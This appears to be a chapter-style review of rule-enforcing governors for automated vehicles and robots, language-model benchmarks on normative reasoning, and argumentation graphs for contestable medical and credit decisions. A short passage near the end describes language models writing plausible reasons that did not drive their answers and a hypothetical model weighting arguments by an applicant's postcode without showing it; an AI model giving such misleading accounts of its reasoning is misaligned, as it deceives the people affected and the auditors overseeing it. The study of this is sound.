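In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) designed a supervisor that can prompt a car to break a rule, whereas governors usually stop a machine from doing so. In their scenario, a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road and can overtake only by breaking the rule against entering the opposite lane.

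The supervisor continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three stakeholders. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below 0.7, the car plans a new path, and the planner can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering the opposite lane.

The driver's score stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds of following the cyclist closely. After that it is

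e^(−0.2 × (t − 10)),

where t is the number of seconds the car has spent close behind. At 12 seconds the score is e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, which is low enough to trigger a new plan. In the simulation, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds, overtook, and reached its destination after 18 seconds. Without the supervisor it stayed behind the cyclist and took 35.

Suryana and colleagues tested this one scenario in simulation and describe no oncoming traffic in it. Their supervisor detects when a stakeholder's reasons are not being met, but they acknowledge that it doesn't resolve conflicts between stakeholders. The planner's settings determine which stakeholder loses out.

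The policymaker's score falls in a similar way, as e^(−0.2 × d), where d is how far the car is over the centre line. If d is in metres, like the other distances in the paper, a car 1.5 metres over the line scores e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74. It could then drive on the wrong side indefinitely without the policymaker's score triggering a new plan. The scores at least make clear why the car changed its path. But "the driver had waited for 12 seconds" explains why the car crossed the line, and it justifies the crossing under traffic law only if the law recognises such an exception.

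### When the governor has the wrong facts

A governor applies its rules to facts that usually come from a learned system, and correct rules don't help if those facts are wrong, as with the false report about the school bus in Austin. Critics can therefore say that a governor doesn't solve the problem of opacity, because it relies on a perception system that is just as hard to read.

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference perception makes. A simulated robot arm had to push a cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13 centimetres wide. The centre cell was off-limits until the arm had taken the cube to a check-in cell and a sign had turned green. A learned model predicted from camera images where each push would leave the cube, and the planner discarded pushes that would break the rules.

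| Version of the system | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| No rules | about 11% |
| Rules, with learned perception | 64.7% |
| Rules, with learned perception and a 4 cm safety margin | 88.7% |
| Rules, with the cube's true position | 93% |

With the same rules, learned perception lowered compliance by 28 percentage points. The predicted position was off by 3 centimetres on average, but about one error in a hundred was 19 centimetres or more, which is wider than a cell. A safety margin of 4 centimetres covers most of the small errors but not the large ones.

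The system also detected violations that had not happened. Under one rule, it ordered the arm to move the cube out of the centre cell if the cube was there without permission. The system gave this order 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre cell. A car with this fault might brake suddenly to correct an offence it hadn't committed, and a count of its traffic violations would not reveal the problem.

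The critics are right that a governor needs accurate facts, but a learned system without one relies on the same cameras. Even with poor perception, the rules made the robot arm comply almost six times as often. The written rules also help engineers find the fault. Waldner and colleagues logged each verdict with its rule and facts, then compared the log with the cube's true position to see whether perception or reasoning had failed. On a real road nobody has a perfect record of the true positions, so investigators would need other evidence, such as a second set of sensors. Those sensors would also help the governor while the car is driving, because a governor that gets all its facts from the driving system's perception will repeat that system's perception errors.

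Even with accurate perception, the rule about the centre cell would be ambiguous. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under several interpretations of it. When no part of the cube could touch the cell at any point along its path, 65.5 percent of runs complied, compared with 97.8 percent when only the position of the cube's centre at rest counted. A legislator who wrote "keep out of the centre cell" would probably not realise that an engineer had to choose between these interpretations.

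### When no good option is available

A governor that filters actions can choose only among the options it receives. If a driving system proposes five paths and all of them follow the car ahead too closely, the governor can only approve a bad path or reject them all. Rejecting them all may be dangerous too. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that robots often can't safely pause mid-task, and that some physical actions are irreversible. A car on a motorway keeps moving while its governor rejects one path after another, so it needs a fallback that engineers have checked in advance, such as slowing down and pulling over.

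A better solution is to apply the norms before the learned system proposes an action. GRACE does this by giving the learned system the permitted types of action, and the Pac-Man agent did much better when it was trained with the norms. Neither method guarantees that a lawful option will exist.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues designed their supervisor to handle cases where every option breaks a rule, by recommending the actions that violate the norms least. If it simply counted broken norms, it would recommend that a car hit a cyclist, which breaks one norm, rather than cross a solid line without signalling, which breaks two, so somebody has to rank or weight the norms first.

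A machine can also end up in violation when a permission it was acting under is withdrawn. In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule partway through each run and turned the sign back to white, which cancelled any permission to be in the centre cell. This left the cube in the forbidden cell in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there with permission. Blocking forbidden moves would not have helped, since the cube was already in the wrong place. The rule about leaving the cell helped, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was in a lawful cell by the next step.

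### Whether there is time to check

Checking every action takes time, which a car may not have. Waldner and colleagues' system needed 17 milliseconds to apply its rules, a tiny delay compared with the 12.5 seconds its planner spent on each push. A car would need a much faster planner, so the time for checking would matter more. At 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, a car travels

13.9 × 0.076 ≈ 1.1 metres

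during the 76 milliseconds that the care robot's governor took on average. That is acceptable for many decisions, since a human driver who takes a second to react travels nearly 14 metres.

But the care robot has far fewer rules than a traffic code. De Sanctis and colleagues also timed their system on artificial sets of up to 60 rules with up to 20 clauses each, and found that the time needed to apply the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. About 300 clauses took around 0.3 seconds, during which the car would travel about 4 metres. Four times as many would take about sixteen times as long, or nearly five seconds, which is far too slow for driving.

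A governor doesn't have to apply every rule at every moment, though. The care robot's rules about meals apply only at mealtimes, and the Chinese traffic-law monitor described earlier first selected the provisions that applied to the scene. Selecting rules saves time, but the governor can't enforce a rule that the selection wrongly leaves out.

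## Arguments that people and language models can dispute

A governor can apply a law only after somebody has translated it into a formal language. Engineers can instead give a language model a bank's lending rules as ordinary text, add the facts of an application, and ask what the rules require. A rejected applicant could then dispute the answer in plain English, without hiring someone who can read formal logic. This would make it easier to build the reason-giving machines that Benzmüller and Lomfeld want, provided that language models apply norms reliably and that a good objection changes the result in a way people can follow.

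### How well language models apply norms

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on basic inferences about obligation and permission. In 640 problems, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a single premise, for example whether an action that isn't permitted can't be obligatory. Another 480 problems had two premises. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 84 percent of the one-premise problems without help, and 97 percent after seeing one solved example of each pattern. On the two-premise problems, it scored 78 percent without help and 92 percent with the examples.

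Negation caused many of the mistakes. Suppose first-year students must submit assignments, and Mia is not a first-year student. It doesn't follow that Mia needn't submit them, because another rule may require her to. A car that made this mistake might conclude that it needn't stop because no school bus is showing its signals, even with a pedestrian on the crossing. GPT-4o also did worse when the statements went against common sense, scoring 72 percent on one-premise problems of this kind and 94 percent on those that agreed with common sense. This weakness is worrying in a legal adviser, because laws apply even when they are surprising.

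Some of the recorded errors may be faults in the test. In the benchmark, the correct conclusion from "You must take care of your health" is that you "can choose to" do so, on the principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. GPT-4o's answer rejected this conclusion because "can choose to" suggests that a person is free not to, and many people would agree.

The word "must" can mislead a model. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked several models whether each of 445 everyday sentences was "deontic". The researchers treated all the sentences as expressing no duty. GPT-4o classified 2 percent of them as deontic, and 98 percent after the researchers added words such as "must" or "should". For Llama-3.1-70B, the figure rose from 1 to 86 percent. The added words influenced people too, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of how obligatory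 the sentences were rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The question probably explains part of this result, since a grammarian would call any sentence containing "must" deontic. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The words also made little consistent difference in 110 scenarios about people who couldn't fulfil a duty. But GPT-4o also missed real duties. Until the researchers added the words, it identified only 6 percent of the sentences that described one. Statutes often create a duty without using the word "must", for instance by making something an offence, and a company manual may use "must" for something as minor as the colour of a form.

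Newer models can solve nearly all short problems. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a classic puzzle from psychology. The model is given a rule, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and four cards that read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". It has to pick the two cards that could reveal a violation, which are "blood" and "no gloves". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 problems about duties, and Qwen3-32B solved 98.8 percent. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 62.5 percent. The models tended to err by choosing cards whose words matched the rule and overlooking a "not".

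Long, cross-referenced rules are much harder for language models. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on American taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. OpenAI's o3 got the best score on the 35 hardest tax calculations, 44.4 percent, by writing programs in the logic language Prolog for other software to run. With examples to imitate, writing programs raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on hard baggage cases from 6 percent to 86 percent, but lowered its score on the tax cases from 41 percent to 22 percent.

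Tools for searching the law also help some models and harm others. A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), tested models that could search a file containing the statute and run calculations. On the hard tax cases, these tools raised the score of GPT-5.2 with its extra reasoning switched off from 30 to 60 percent, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36 to 54. The score of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11 percent.

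The way a model applies a rule can also change without notice. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules whose exceptions have exceptions. Their company makes a rule engine that competes with language models, so they had an interest in finding failures. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. They ran the other seven cases ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times. By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. A model can presumably get worse without notice too, and an applicant who has learned how it applies an exception can't count on it doing the same a month later.

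A model can also reach the right decision for the wrong reasons, which creates a problem for people who want to challenge it. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the rules don't cover. One model rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, overlooking a valid waiver. Another notices the waiver and rejects the claim because it isn't covered. Both decisions are correct, but a claimant who received the first explanation would appeal over the deadline, win that point and still have her claim rejected. Across six models with public weights, between 24.8 and 76.7 percent of correct decisions had grounds that were incomplete or inconsistent with the rules and evidence. These rates are approximate, since human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels in 84 percent of the 360 responses they checked.

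According to *CORDA* (2026), some models also fail to follow a stated hierarchy of moral norms, even when explicitly instructed to.

The strongest models in these tests include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both available by spring 2026, and later ones may do much better. But accuracy alone wouldn't make their decisions contestable. If an applicant objects in a chat and the model changes its answer, nobody can tell whether the change was due to the strength of the argument or the applicant's persistence.

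### Graphs of attacking arguments

An argumentation framework shows explicitly how an objection affects the outcome. It is a graph of arguments that attack or support one another, with a rule for deciding which prevail. In the simplest kind, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, arguments can attack but not support one another. The most cautious of the usual rules accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and no other arguments are involved, the rule accepts neither.

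*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) applies such graphs to credit card applications. Suppose a bank approves them by default and has two precedents. It once rejected someone with a limited credit history. It later approved someone who had a limited credit history and an insufficient income, but also a long and stable employment history. The rejection attacks the default, and the approval attacks the rejection because it reached the opposite result in a more specific case. A new application attacks any precedent with a feature that the applicant lacks, which removes that precedent from consideration.

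| New applicant | Precedents that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| limited credit history, good relationship with the bank | the rejection | rejected |
| limited credit history, insufficient income, stable job | both, and the approval defeats the rejection | approved |
| limited credit history, sufficient income, stable job | the rejection | rejected |

The last applicant is better off than the one the bank approves, and is rejected because of it. Having enough income makes the favourable precedent irrelevant, since the method doesn't account for whether a feature counts for or against an applicant. Anyone who sees the graph can find and dispute the attack that caused this bad result. An applicant rejected by a neural network would have no comparable step to dispute.

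A governor could use such graphs to handle exceptions. In Alcaraz's design for learning agents, when an agent violates a norm, the software builds a graph from different stakeholders' viewpoints to work out whether the situation creates an exception.

### Support and numerical strengths

In Dung's graphs, an attack either succeeds completely or fails, so a weak objection that nobody answers defeats a strong argument. Later frameworks allow arguments to support one another and give each argument a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before other arguments are considered. A widely used rule, DF-QuAD, then calculates the final strengths.

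It starts by combining all the arguments on each side. If the supporters of a claim have strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, their combined strength is

s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

and the combined strength a of the attackers works the same way. A side with no arguments gets 0. If the claim's base score is b, its final strength is

- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if the support is stronger
- b − b(a − s), if the attack is stronger
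- b, if they are equal.

Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients. The claim "admit patient A first" starts at 0.5, which favours neither side. One argument supports it with a strength of 0.8, because A has the lower oxygen level. Another attacks it with a strength of 0.4, because patient B has waited longer. The support is stronger, so the claim rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70.

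A doctor then notices that the sensor on A's finger was loose. She adds this as an attack on the argument about oxygen, with a strength of 0.75. That argument falls to

0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2.

It is now weaker than the argument about waiting, so the claim falls to

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.40.

If the hospital admits A first only when the claim is above 0.5, the doctor's objection has changed the decision. She disputed one reason and didn't have to attack the conclusion or persuade a model. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic. B's relatives could also ask why waiting counts for only 0.4.

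### Language models that draft the arguments

Such graphs are rarely used in practice because they take a long time to write by hand. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model draft the arguments and link each to the passage it came from, while a formal rule determines which arguments prevail. If a physician adds that a patient has a condition that makes a drug unsafe, the software recalculates the whole graph, and the recommendation may change.

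In one of several such systems, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues assign a language model to each of the bank's past cases. The model judges whether the case is relevant to a new applicant and which features the two share. Dung's method then determines the result. On invented credit-card applications, the system predicted the correct outcome better than a single prompt containing all the cases, but only when the new applicant had many relevant features.

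Most of these systems draft new arguments for each case. ArgEval, which Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) describe in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, prepares its arguments in advance. It recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in four steps:

1. A language model reads four clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. The researchers kept nine of them.
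2. For each treatment, the model drafts arguments for and against, gives them base scores, and states when each one applies. An argument against surgery might apply only if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain.
3. When a patient arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts from the description. Ordinary software removes the arguments that don't apply.
4. The DF-QuAD rule calculates a score for each treatment.

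The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three genetic test results, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. It included sex as a distraction because sex normally makes no difference to treatment. An expert oncologist helped write and check the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. The rules produced 3,240 labels.

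ArgEval's scores matched between 44 and 88 percent of these labels, depending on its settings and the language model. Scores taken directly from the same two language models matched 86 and 88 percent. The best versions of ArgEval were about as accurate as these direct scores and needed much less computation, since most of the language model's processing happened only once.

The matching was lenient, however. A score of 0.5 or more matched "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe", and 0.5 or less matched "not recommended". A program that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label but be no use to a doctor. The best versions also did well when Dejl and colleagues measured whether better treatments ranked higher, a test that a program giving every treatment the same score would fail.

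### Local and global contestation

A system is locally contestable if a challenge changes only the case in dispute, and globally contestable if the challenge can also improve its decisions in other cases. Under Australia's robodebt scheme, people could contest their own debts, but the scheme kept producing the same kind of debt for other people.

Dejl and colleagues tested global contestation on a version of ArgEval that matched 80 percent of the labels. For one patient, it ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a long course of radiotherapy, above a suitable one. The graph already contained the right objection to the long course, that a shorter one usually suits elderly patients better, but arguments about the patient's good general fitness outweighed it. The researchers therefore raised the scores of the objections slightly and lowered those of the supporting arguments. ArgEval also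 had the right argument against surgery but failed to apply it to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two facts that the language model had to look for.

After these corrections, the match rate across all 360 patients rose from 80 to 88 percent, which means about 250 more labels matched. A doctor who challenged a chatbot's answer about this patient would have corrected only that one recommendation.

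The design of the test partly explains the size of the gain. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a single correction could affect 120 of them, whereas a hospital's patients vary far more. The researchers also chose a version with room for improvement, knew the correct labels, and measured the gain on the same set of patients.

Global contestation can also spread mistakes. Suppose a doctor lowers the score of an argument because of one unusual patient. The decision for that patient improves, but decisions for 30 others may get worse, and their doctors never see the change. A hospital would need to rerun earlier cases before accepting a correction, and have someone review every decision that changed. The rerun would also show which past patients had received a recommendation that the hospital now rejects. With ArgEval, this takes little computation, since only the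 calculation has to be repeated if the facts are already on file.

### Evaluative AI

All these systems can still recommend an answer. Software usually recommends one option and then explains it, which can fix people's attention on that option. Some people accept it too easily, and others dismiss it without much thought. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which presents the evidence for and against each of several options without recommending one.

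Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose using argumentation frameworks to support decisions. In their example, a patient's symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. The doctor can follow the links from a cough to viral pneumonia to antiviral drugs, and dispute any link. The software also ranks the treatments, with antivirals and antibiotics tied at 0.40 and a drug that opens the airways at 0.31.

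They consider the ranking to be the system's preference given the evidence, not a final decision, but a tired doctor may not see the difference. In van der Waa and colleagues' triage experiment, professionals took the agent's disagreement as a sign that they should change their minds, and seeing an option ranked first could easily have the same effect. The ranking may also be fragile, since any small change to one side's evidence would break the tie between antivirals and antibiotics. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing methods keep rankings stable when the evidence changes slightly.

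Software could avoid this by listing the evidence without scores, in a fixed order. Its choice of options and evidence would still influence the doctor, who would also have more to read. The extra reading makes this approach impossible for a car that has to act within a second, and awkward in an emergency unit. It is more suitable for planning cancer treatment over several days, or for engineers and regulators deciding how much room cars should give cyclists. Even there, as Vasileiou and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments takes less time than working without the machine.

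### Whether the strengths are arbitrary

Critics can question what a strength of 0.8 measures, since in ArgEval the language model just outputs the base scores when asked for them. The results depend heavily on how these scores are set. In one version, the match rate fell from 69 to 44 percent when the model also scored the treatments themselves, instead of every treatment starting at 0.5.

The rule for combining strengths is a choice too. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, describe several alternatives to DF-QuAD. Under one of them, the quadratic energy rule, software adds up the support, subtracts the attacks, and converts a difference of x into an effect of x²/(1 + x²). Applied to the two patients and the loose sensor, the rules disagree:

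| Rule | "Admit patient A first" before the doctor's objection | After it |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Under the quadratic rule, the doctor's objection doesn't change who gets the bed. No single objection to the oxygen reading could change it, because even one with a strength of 1 would leave that reading at 0.4, equal to the argument about waiting. Both rules have sensible properties, such as that a stronger attack never raises a claim's strength, so a hospital can't use those properties to choose between them. Someone has to choose a rule before the patients arrive, and should have to defend that choice.

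The exact numbers often don't affect the decision. Under DF-QuAD, any objection to the oxygen reading stronger than 0.5 brings the claim below 0.5, so two doctors who rate the loose sensor at 0.6 and 0.9 can still agree on the decision. When the decision depends on whether a score is 0.48 or 0.52, the software can flag the case as too close to call. A neural network's decision can also depend on differences this small, but nobody can see them.

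### Whether the arguments are the model's own reasons

A language model can write plausible reasons that had no influence on its answer, as the experiments with hints showed, and it could do the same when it drafts a graph. Dejl and colleagues reply that the graph is a faithful explanation because the recommendation is calculated from it. They are right about the calculation, since the treatment's score comes from the graph's arguments and numbers, whatever else happened inside the model.

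A graph of arguments doesn't show how the model chose the arguments and their numbers. Suppose a bank's model drafts a new graph for each applicant. It could rate "has a stable job" at 0.8 for people from one postcode and 0.5 for people from another. The graph would accurately show that the job counted for 0.5, but the applicant would never learn that her postcode was the reason. The bank or an auditor could test for this by submitting the same application with a different postcode.

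ArgEval's design removes much of this danger. The language model writes the arguments and scores before it has seen any patient, so it can't mark down an argument because of who the patient is. The model could still misread the facts of some patients more often than others, but a doctor can compare a short list of facts with the medical record.

Neither design prevents the model from leaving something out. Readers can catch an invented argument by following the link to its source, but someone who knows the subject has to notice a missing one, as the doctor did with the loose sensor.

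### The advantage of skilled arguers

If arguments decide cases, people who argue well will tend to win, and the bank can afford better arguers than a rejected applicant can. Formal rules can even reward tricks that a human judge would see through. Go back to the two patients before anyone noticed the loose sensor, when the claim stood at 0.70. Suppose B's relatives submit the argument about waiting in four different wordings, and the software treats each as a separate attack of 0.4. The combined attack is

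1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87,

which is more than the support of 0.8, so the claim falls to about 0.46 and B gets the bed. The relatives have added no new reason. The hospital would need somebody, or another program, to merge arguments that make the same point.

An expert could also work backwards from the desired result. Yin and colleagues study graphs in which each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how relevant one argument is to another. Their algorithm takes a target strength for a claim and adjusts the weights until the claim reaches it. It worked well on artificial graphs. They intend it for people whose preferences the system has misjudged, and it can show an applicant which links affected her result most. But a hospital that wanted to admit patient A despite the loose sensor could use it too. Cutting the weight of the link from "B has waited longer" to 0.25 reduces that attack from 0.4 to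 0.1, and the claim recovers to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.55.

Global contestation offers some protection here. If the hospital can't change a weight for only one patient, it has to discount everyone's wait to discount B's, and patients who lose their place as a result will have grounds to object. A record of who changed each number, and when, would help them. Language models could also narrow the gap in skill by drafting objections for people without a lawyer. But the bank would have the same models, and staff who know which arguments have worked before, so the applicant would still need a reviewer who looks for the arguments she missed.
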